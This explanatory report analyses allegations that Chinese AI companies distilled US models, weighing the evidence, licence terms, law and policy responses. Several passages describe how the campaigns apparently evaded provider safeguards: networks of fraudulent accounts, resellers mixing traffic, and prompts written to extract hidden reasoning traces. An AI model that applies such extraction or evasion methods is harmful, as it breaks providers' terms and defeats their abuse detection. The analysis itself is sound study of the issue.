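| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-5; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, writing, question answering, agent functions |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Software engineering, mathematics, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
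| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer-service dialogue, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | Reasoning traces, software engineering, reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and 4.5; GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and its Codex version, and the Pro and Mini versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent functions |
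| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | Billions of tokens of output |

Five of these companies also appear in Anthropic's September report. StepFun is only in the advisory, while Xiaomi and SenseTime are only in Anthropic's report. For Alibaba, the advisory covers late 2025 and Anthropic's count covers May to July 2026, so neither document confirms the other's account of a particular campaign.

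The advisory's broadest conclusion is that distillation forms the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI models. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of questions a company asks does not show how much of its model's ability came from the answers. Even 10 billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, the base model for R1. Those tokens might still matter a great deal in later training, but that is a narrower claim than the agencies make.

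The agencies also write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this alleges the government knew what the companies were doing, not that it directed them, and that the agencies hedged the claim of awareness.

A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called the allegations groundless and urged the United States to stop making them, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026). As reported, neither reply addressed the particular companies and models. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

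### DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure

The agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the "true cost" of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied the computing time for V3's official training by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million GPU-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

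DeepSeek said in the same report that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Many people still repeated it as the cost of creating a frontier model from scratch, or as the cost of R1. The agencies are right that using the figure this way is misleading, and it would be misleading even if DeepSeek had never queried a rival's model.

The price of the answers themselves would hardly change the total. At 2,000 tokens per reply and $15 per million output tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would cost

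150,000 × 2,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $4,500

Ten billion tokens at the same price would cost $150,000, or less than 3% of $5.6 million. So the objection matters only if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data without a US model, or some share of what US developers spent on their own models. The agencies don't estimate either amount.

Even if DeepSeek used distilled data for V3, the $5.6 million could be an accurate figure for its computing bill, but it would be a poor guide to what the project would cost a company with no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. That statement does not cover fine-tuning, where a rival's answers would be most useful.

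### Models newer than the campaigns

The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. These dates can't all be right, because DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after both. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and xAI released Grok 4 in July.

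Three of the models also came out too late for the stated period. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so nobody could have collected answers from Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's public service in mid-2025.

The most likely explanation is careless drafting. DeepSeek released several updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may have meant these as well as the originals. They may also have dated the end of the campaign too early, since the advisory's summary gives no end date. Or someone may have made a more serious error by merging records from different periods or misreading them.

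The mismatch does not clear DeepSeek, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available before V3 and R1, and OpenAI's complaint in January 2025 was about its own models. But most of the advisory's list is useless as evidence of how DeepSeek made the original R1, the model that started the dispute.

The MiniMax entry has a similar problem. It lists Gemini 3 Pro among the models MiniMax used to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. MiniMax could have used Gemini 3 Pro to improve a later version of M2. The dates in StepFun's entry are consistent, as all the models it lists were available by the end of 2025.

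Some of the names in Moonshot's entry are also odd. Nano Banana is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which the advisory lists separately. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a developer would have had little to learn from it in mid-2025. OpenAI publishes the weights of GPT-oss-20b under a permissive licence, so Moonshot could have run that model on its own computers without breaking into anyone's service or appearing in OpenAI's traffic. These names look copied from several sources without much checking.

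The claim about Fable 5 matters more, because the agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from it to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was already in dispute in July. A few weeks would be enough time to collect answers and fine-tune a model, but not to build one from scratch.

Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, lends this claim little support. Anthropic says that only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. It also says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the customer requests it relayed in the ten-day period to Opus. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish, but there is little public evidence for this allegation.

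### How the volumes compare with ordinary use

A developer that wants to compare its model with Claude has to ask Claude a lot of questions. The software-repair test SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems. If an agent makes 100 requests while working on each one, then

500 problems × 100 requests × 3 runs = 150,000 exchanges

That equals DeepSeek's entire February total. Such an evaluation would not be distillation, though it might still break Anthropic's rules on access from China.

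Volume alone is therefore weak evidence of what DeepSeek was doing in that period. Anthropic's better evidence is the content of the requests, which were for Claude to grade answers against criteria and write out the reasoning behind completed responses. A developer that only wanted to measure Claude's score would have no obvious need for either. The prompts that Google counted and the requests that OpenAI counted were also attempts to obtain reasoning that the companies hide, so even though the numbers are small, ordinary testing is an unlikely explanation for most of them.

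Programming might account for tens of millions of exchanges, which is more than evaluation plausibly could. If 2,000 programmers each used a coding agent that made 320 requests a day, they would generate 640,000 exchanges a day, the rate in Anthropic's June letter about Alibaba. Alibaba employs far more than 2,000 people. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop internal infrastructure, and the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for its software work. Some of the traffic probably came from employees who used Claude heavily because they wanted a good programming assistant.

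The content of the requests is again stronger evidence. Anthropic says Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request to obtain Claude's reasoning, then saved the results in a form suitable for fine-tuning. Programmers who only want working code don't usually do this. But Anthropic does not say what share of the 151 million exchanges had these features, and it does not compare the traffic with that of its largest legitimate customers.

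Dividing the traffic among accounts makes it look even more ordinary. The June letter implies an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for one person. On OpenAI's service, the average was about four suspicious requests per user. Providers would miss most of this activity if they judged each account separately, so they have to work out which accounts belong together.

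The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained. In the controlled experiments, 1,000 well-chosen reasoning traces greatly improved a student model, so even 150,000 exchanges could be valuable if they contained detailed solutions. An exchange that contains only a short grade on another model's answer contributes much less.

Anthropic says its own research found large improvements from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It gives no figures, but the published experiments make the claim believable. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, says a student model's abilities also depend partly on the computing power available to train it, which traffic records do not show.

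### Linking accounts to companies

Anthropic says it identified the companies named in its February post with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations from industry partners. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek sent traffic in coordinated patterns and shared payment methods. This is good evidence that one operator controlled the accounts, but it does not identify the operator.

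Metadata associated with particular employees linked the accounts to a company. If details on many accounts match a company's senior staff, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A few researchers may have acted without the company's approval, especially where the total was as small as 150,000 exchanges, but that is much harder to imagine at 13 million, let alone 151 million.

Resellers make the identification harder. In February, Anthropic described one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. In September, it reported that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A network address may therefore identify only the reseller, and attributing an entire account to one company could count other customers' requests as that company's.

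Each count is a minimum only if the provider has attributed the traffic correctly. Undetected campaigns and purchased transcripts would raise the true total, while misattributed requests would lower it. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's work because it doesn't publish an error rate or the metadata behind its conclusions. It has reasons to withhold the metadata, which would help the operators avoid detection and might expose personal information.

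Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies all accuse DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Anthropic says that partners saw the same operators on their own platforms. This agreement strengthens the accusations, but less than it might seem to, because the accusers may be relying partly on the same evidence. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other developers and the authorities, and Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI shared its findings with the Frontier Model Forum and through government channels. The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot give no account numbers or request counts that would help a reader tell whether the evidence overlaps.

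### From collected answers to training

A provider can see that a user asked for 10,000 worked solutions, but normally not whether the user discarded them, tested a model with them or trained one on them. Even if the user did train a model on them, the provider doesn't know how many solutions passed the user's filters or how well the model would have performed without them.

A developer that uses a coding assistant such as Claude to write its training software describes its work in its requests, which could provide direct evidence of training. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and that Xiaomi had Claude convert saved conversations into cleaner training examples.

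This may be how Anthropic concluded that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but Anthropic does not say so. The number of exchanges alone could not support such a specific claim. Anthropic published none of the underlying code or messages, so people outside the two companies cannot check the claim themselves.

Even code from a training run would not show how large the effect is. Only Alibaba has the data and records needed to measure it.

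## Testimony, contracts and law

On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, testified under oath in Oakland, California, in his lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning trained its own models on their answers. Musk replied that AI companies generally do this. When Savitt suggested that this meant yes, Musk answered "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models to Train*.

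Savitt then asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's technology in any way in its development. Musk said it was "standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI". That could mean just comparing the two models' test scores, or training Grok on grades from OpenAI's model, which would be distillation.

Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) called Musk's admission perhaps the biggest revelation of the trial up to that point. An admission made under oath and against the speaker's own interest is better evidence than a competitor's accusation, but this one is vague. In the exchange that WIRED quotes, Musk did not name any models, dates or quantities, so readers can't tell from it how much OpenAI's models contributed to Grok.

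His claim about the rest of the industry is much weaker evidence, because he gave no examples and had an obvious reason to make xAI's conduct sound normal. It may well be true, since every frontier developer can buy its rivals' answers, but one competitor's word is not enough to establish it.

### Cutting off a competitor

OpenAI relied on the testimony four months later. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, had bought Cursor, a programming tool that sends its users' requests to models from several developers. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would wind down Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. It proposed a final date of 12 November, which gave the longest notice the contract allowed, and said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime, including the forthcoming Astra.

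In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. In the exchange that WIRED quotes, Musk admitted to some distillation but did not mention the terms. Still, OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its output to build competing models, and it is hard to see how xAI could have distilled OpenAI's models into Grok without violating those terms.

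OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of distillation, but Cursor's position between programmers and the models they use created a risk. A coding tool receives every answer the models give, including long records of an agent at work, so its owner could save real programming sessions for training without writing any questions. OpenAI also sells its own coding agent, Codex, so it had a commercial reason to stop supplying a rival product whatever SpaceX intended.

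Anthropic had already made similar decisions. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding tool Windsurf, it cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. That August it revoked OpenAI's own access to the Claude API, which OpenAI had used for benchmarking and safety tests, according to the website AI Hackers. Frontier developers are one another's customers as well as competitors, and each has reason to worry about how the others use its models' answers.

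### American products on Chinese models

Abilities also pass from Chinese developers to American ones, mostly with permission. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees said that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

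If the Chinese developer Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, as US agencies allege, then an American product built on Kimi K3 also benefits from those answers, even if the company that makes it has never used Claude or agreed to Anthropic's terms. Sanctions against Moonshot could still affect that company. Just Security warned that blocking sanctions would raise hard questions for US firms that had built products on Chinese models under permissive licences.

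### What the terms and licences allow

Most closed developers forbid customers to train competing models on the output of the developers' models, but the clauses vary in scope. OpenAI's consumer terms, in force since January 2026, prohibit using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. They also prohibit extracting output automatically, which would cover most large-scale collection through the chat application, whatever its purpose.

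The current agreement for OpenAI's business customers contains the same ban on competing models, subject to a "Permitted Exception". An older version, the *Business Terms*, set out two exceptions. Customers could train models that classify or organise data, provided they did not distribute or sell them, and could fine-tune the models that OpenAI offered for that purpose on its service.

Under Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, which cover schools, customers may not use Claude to build a competing product, including by training competing AI models, unless Anthropic approves. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes the same clause from Anthropic's commercial agreement. The clause is broader than OpenAI's because a competing product need not be a model. It also bars customers from helping anyone else do so, so it would apply to a customer that sold transcripts to a rival laboratory.

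Google's terms for the Gemini API have likewise barred developers from using the service to build models that compete with it.

In April 2026, the month of Musk's testimony, xAI's *Terms of Service* for consumers prohibited distilling its service or using output to develop competing models. The company has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, and its rule for businesses is now the strictest of the group. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) forbid business customers to train any AI system on output unless their order form allows it. A hospital would need permission to train a small letter-sorting model on Grok's answers, even though it doesn't compete with AI developers.

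xAI's licence for the downloadable Grok 2 model seems to contradict itself. It forbids using the model's outputs to train other general-purpose models, but a later clause states that the agreement imposes no restrictions on any use of them. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

Meta has made its licences more permissive. It released the first LLaMA in February 2023 for non-commercial research only. The Llama 2 licence, published that July, allowed commercial use but prohibited using the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that prohibition with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers may now train other models on the output, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". In August 2026 Meta released the weights of a newer model, Muse Glimmer, and highlighted its own use of distillation in training, according to Caixin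 Global.

DeepSeek went furthest, releasing R1 under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, and stating explicitly that users could distil it to train other models.

| Developer and document | Training other models on the output | Conditions or exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business agreement | Forbidden if the model competes with OpenAI | A "Permitted Exception" |
| Google, Gemini API terms | Forbidden if the model competes with the service | Google sells distillation as a service |
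| Anthropic, commercial terms | Forbidden if the model competes with Anthropic | Anthropic's express approval |
| SpaceXSI, business terms | Forbidden for any AI system | Permission in the order form |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 licence | Allowed | A distributed model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| DeepSeek, R1 licence | Allowed, including distillation | Copies of R1 must keep the licence notice |

These differences follow the companies' business models. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access, so they could lose customers to a copy. DeepSeek and Meta gave these models away, so they had little to lose if others trained on their answers, and they could not easily have enforced a ban.

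### Training on other people's text

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI restrict training on their models' output, but they built those models partly from text whose authors object to its use. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued all four companies, along with Meta and Perplexity, accusing them of using pirated copies of books.

In June 2025 Musk's social network, X, also banned developers from using its posts or API to train large AI models (Vidonne 2025, *X ban using its content or API*). Vidonne suggested that X wanted to keep the posts for its own models. SpaceXSI's consumer terms let the company train on users' conversations with Grok unless those users are logged in and opt out.

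The developers reply that training on public text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. They argue that a model learns patterns from a book and does not replace it. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

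That defence does not explain why the developers' own output should have more protection than a novelist's book. A distiller could equally argue that its student model learned patterns from Claude's answers. The developers' better argument is that customers agree to a restriction when they open an account, whereas many authors published their work without asking readers to agree to one. This argument treats distillation as a broken promise, so it helps only against someone who made the promise.

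### What a lawsuit would have to prove

A claim for breach of contract fits the facts best. The developer would have to show that the defendant accepted its terms, used the output to train a competing model, and caused a loss by doing so. Traffic records can help show acceptance, but proof of the training usually depends on the defendant's own records.

When a laboratory gets answers through a reseller, the agreement may be with the reseller and not the laboratory. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that OpenAI's restriction does not follow the data once a customer shares it. OpenAI gives customers ownership of the output, so on this view a stranger who downloads a published collection of answers has not agreed to the restriction. The argument seems sound for that stranger but less convincing for a laboratory that pays a reseller to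 collect answers, because American law also allows claims against someone who knowingly induces another party to break a contract.

The contract also affects what a developer can recover. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* capped each side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A laboratory that had bought $480,000 worth of answers in that period would owe OpenAI at most $480,000, unless OpenAI proved that the laboratory had acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Deliberate distillation through false accounts would probably qualify as wilful misconduct. The same terms sent most disputes to a single arbitrator in San Francisco, though OpenAI could ask a court for an order to stop unauthorised use. Arbitration is normally private, so a successful claim might produce no public ruling for others to cite.

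Courts have also limited how far a company's terms can control text it does not own. In 2024 Alsup dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collects public web pages. He reasoned in part that X was trying to create its own version of copyright over its users' posts. A distiller would probably cite that ruling against a developer that had assigned all its output to customers. The developer could answer that it was enforcing a bargain with a paying customer, while Bright Data had collected posts that anyone could read.

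Copyright offers developers less protection. US law protects only works with a human author, a rule that the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025 when it rejected Stephen Thaler's attempt to register a picture generated by his software. A developer therefore has no copyright to enforce in an answer that a model writes by itself. Even if such answers were protected, OpenAI and SpaceXSI would not hold the copyright, because they assign their rights in output to the customer. Developers have a stronger claim to the software around the model, but a distiller does not copy that software.

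The closest copyright precedent may be Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that Ross had infringed copyright by training a competing legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions, and that this was not fair use. Ross appealed. Like distillers, Ross trained on a competitor's material to compete with it, but human editors wrote that material, whereas distillers train on a model's output.

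A trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant obtained it by improper means. Federal law excludes reverse engineering from improper means, so a distiller could argue that studying a product's answers is lawful. The developer would also struggle to claim that answers it has sold to the public are secret.

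One line of cases may help developers. Compulife, a Florida company, let the public look up life-insurance quotes one at a time. Competitors used an automated program to collect about 43 million of them. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking so much of a database could be improper even though each quote was public. Developers could make the same argument about the collection of millions of answers, although a model does not retrieve its answers from a database. Their argument is stronger for reasoning traces, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold.

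The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what the owner has authorised. In 2021 the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had searched a database in exchange for money, but the court held that he had not violated the Act because he was entitled to use the database for his work. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on the answers has misused them without violating the Act.

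Using false accounts may violate the act, especially when the provider has already banned their operator. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that the company Power Ventures violated the act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network addresses. Anthropic alleges that large networks of fraudulent accounts were operated for companies in a country where it does not sell Claude. These allegations are closer to the Power Ventures case than to *Van Buren*.

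A dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ suggests that breach of contract would be the best claim. In 2022 an appeals court found that LinkedIn probably could not use the computer-access law to stop hiQ from collecting public profiles. Later that year a trial judge ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

None of these cases involved a language model trained on another model's answers, so lawyers on both sides have to argue by analogy.

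### Why developers lobby more than they sue

US developers have taken their complaints about Chinese companies to Congress and the White House. A Chinese specialist in intellectual-property compliance told Caixin Global that they did so because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. The uncertainty matters, but it can't be the only reason, since a company can sue for breach of contract even if no law defines distillation.

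Litigation would also expose the company that brings it. Semafor described the Musk trial as a reminder that technology companies seldom sue one another because lawsuits reveal a lot. Musk admitted to distillation in a case he had started. A developer that sued over training data would face questions about its own data, and its lawyers would have to argue against training on someone else's text while their colleagues defended the practice in copyright cases.

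Even winning a lawsuit outright might achieve little, because a Chinese company with no significant assets in the United States could ignore the judgment, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The US government can do things that a court in a private dispute can't, such as restricting a company's access to American chips. Anthropic has long supported such restrictions for other reasons, so lobbying for them also serves those aims.

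### The memoranda and the bill

In its memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House promised to share information about distillation campaigns with US developers, help them coordinate their defences, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum set no penalties. The State Department also told its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

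In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) judged these steps reasonable but weak, and compared them with two decades of ineffective American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He was most disappointed that the memorandum did not mention export controls on chips, which he considered the most effective tool. President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping within weeks, which may explain the omission. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the American policy institute IAPS, also urged the administration to connect distillation with chip export controls.

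A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the memorandum differently, as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. Both views are probably partly right. The American government can have good evidence of distillation and still be more concerned about it because the Chinese models are competitive.

A stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, was introduced in Congress on 15 April and cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee a week later. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies that extract abilities from US models and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers and update its findings every year for three years.

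Officials would then vote on whether to add those companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The bill would also allow, but not require, the president to freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. An article in Just Security argued that this discretion was useful because the government could offer to hold back sanctions if a company stopped. The article favoured moving from the Entity List to full blocking sanctions in stages, and accepted that cloud providers had legitimate worries about compliance costs.

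The required assessment could matter as much as the sanctions. It would have to examine how much distillation contributes to each company's models. Just Security acknowledged that the public record did not yet show this.

On 5 June Trump signed a second memorandum, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It is mostly about speeding up the adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One paragraph gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, or until 3 October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partnerships could include sharing intelligence, vetting staff, running joint tests and improving data-centre security. The memorandum defines eleven terms but not malicious distillation, and it creates no penalties.

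### The industry letter of July 2026

By July the dispute over Kimi K3 had raised the possibility of limits on Chinese models, or on open models generally. Twenty-five companies, investors and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), on 24 July. The signatories included Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Palantir. According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft had organised the letter, and the number of signatories later grew to 235, including Amazon and OpenAI.

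Most of the letter defends open weights. The signatories argue that downloadable models lower costs, encourage competition and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of a model once they release it, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models also creates risks.

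The signatories call distillation a widely used technique for improving and evaluating models, and ask policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and want the government to address these through targeted legal and commercial measures instead of broad restrictions on the technique.

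This wording explains how OpenAI could sign the letter after accusing DeepSeek of distillation. The signatories agree that unlawful extraction is bad but don't specify what makes extraction unlawful, which the law has not settled. A company could therefore sign whether it regards any breach of its terms as unlawful or thinks most distillation is ordinary competition.

The letter never mentions China, but Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, treated the availability of Chinese models as the real issue and asked whether the signatories were sincere. Some signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said earlier in the year that open models produced a quarter of all tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) pointed out that organisations running open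 models, unlike Google and Amazon, often have no specialised chips of their own, which makes them natural customers for Nvidia. This doesn't make the letter's argument wrong, but Nvidia has an interest in supporting open models, just as Anthropic has an interest in opposing distillation.

The administration was already making a similar distinction. The week it accused Moonshot, Kratsios said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that the distinction could let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting the open models that American businesses use.

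### Restrictions since the summer

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response that combined technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for American open models. The House chairs' November report fits this description, since it recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure but not banning them outright.

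A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November may have the most immediate impact of any measure, though it is not mainly aimed at distillation. It requires licences intended to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that computing power entirely, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

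The same article contains rare evidence from the Chinese side. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but delayed it. One person familiar with the matter said this was partly because of improved safeguards against distillation. If that is true, Z.ai was counting on answers from US models to finish its own. But the source is anonymous, Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and a model of that size could easily run late for other reasons. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

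## What public tests and rankings show

Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models several times its size, and outsiders can check this by asking them all the same questions. Researchers, journalists and competitors often test new models within days of release, through the same apps and APIs that a distiller would use. The scores from these tests are the main evidence that Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American ones. Treating the narrowing gap as evidence of copying, as some people do, is much harder to justify.

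### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 39% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored nearly 90%.

The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. On a combined index described below, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 47 with maximum reasoning effort, 34 with low effort and 28 with reasoning switched off. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot ran all of its own K3 benchmarks at maximum effort.

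A benchmark can't rank models if it is far too hard or far too easy for them. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the best model passed 10.8% of its attempts, while K3, Mistral Large 4 and Qwen 3.8 Max all scored 0%. Those three could differ greatly in ability, but this test wouldn't show it.

### How votes become a rating

Many tasks have no single right answer, so the website Arena asks people to vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Statisticians then convert the votes into ratings, chosen so that the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, borrowed from chess, the formula is

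P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. On Arena's ranking for web-page code, The Decoder reported 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The difference is 48 points, and 10^(−48/400) is about 0.76, so K3 should win 1/1.76, or 57%, of their contests. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, rated 1,618, it should win 59%.

The same formula can also convert a vote share into a rating difference. If 57 of 100 voters prefer model A, its estimated lead is 400 × log₁₀(57/43), or 49 points. But the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 47% to 67%, which corresponds to a range from 21 points behind to 123 points ahead. A hundred votes are therefore too few to show which model is better, and a ranking of closely matched models needs thousands.

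A 57% win rate is also a modest lead. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller, cheaper GPT-5 mini about 56% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even though OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge. Voters can tell whether a web page looks good and its buttons work, but few will check whether the code is secure. The crowd workers in Gudibande and colleagues' experiment had a similar problem judging answers that sounded like ChatGPT's, so a preference ranking may overrate a student that has mainly learned its teacher's style.

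### Combining many tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, averages several evaluations into its Intelligence Index. When Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, the index combined nine evaluations and K3 scored 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company later changed the tests. On version 4.3, which has ten evaluations, K3 scores 44 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 47, down from 59. Neither model had become worse, so scores can only be compared within one version of the index.

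Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, puts many benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = σ(a(C − D))

where a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Epoch AI, a research group, fits all these values together, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

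Suppose a is 0.2 and a benchmark has a difficulty of 160. A model with a capability of 158 should score 40%, and one with 163 should score 65%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130, the models should score 99.6% and 99.9%. Someone who looked only at the easier test would conclude that the weaker model had caught up.

### Telling a test from a copy

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's models and published the results that August. Each gave the other access for these tests, with some safeguards relaxed. A few weeks before publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to the Claude API but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. The two companies could separate testing from other uses because they had discussed it in advance.

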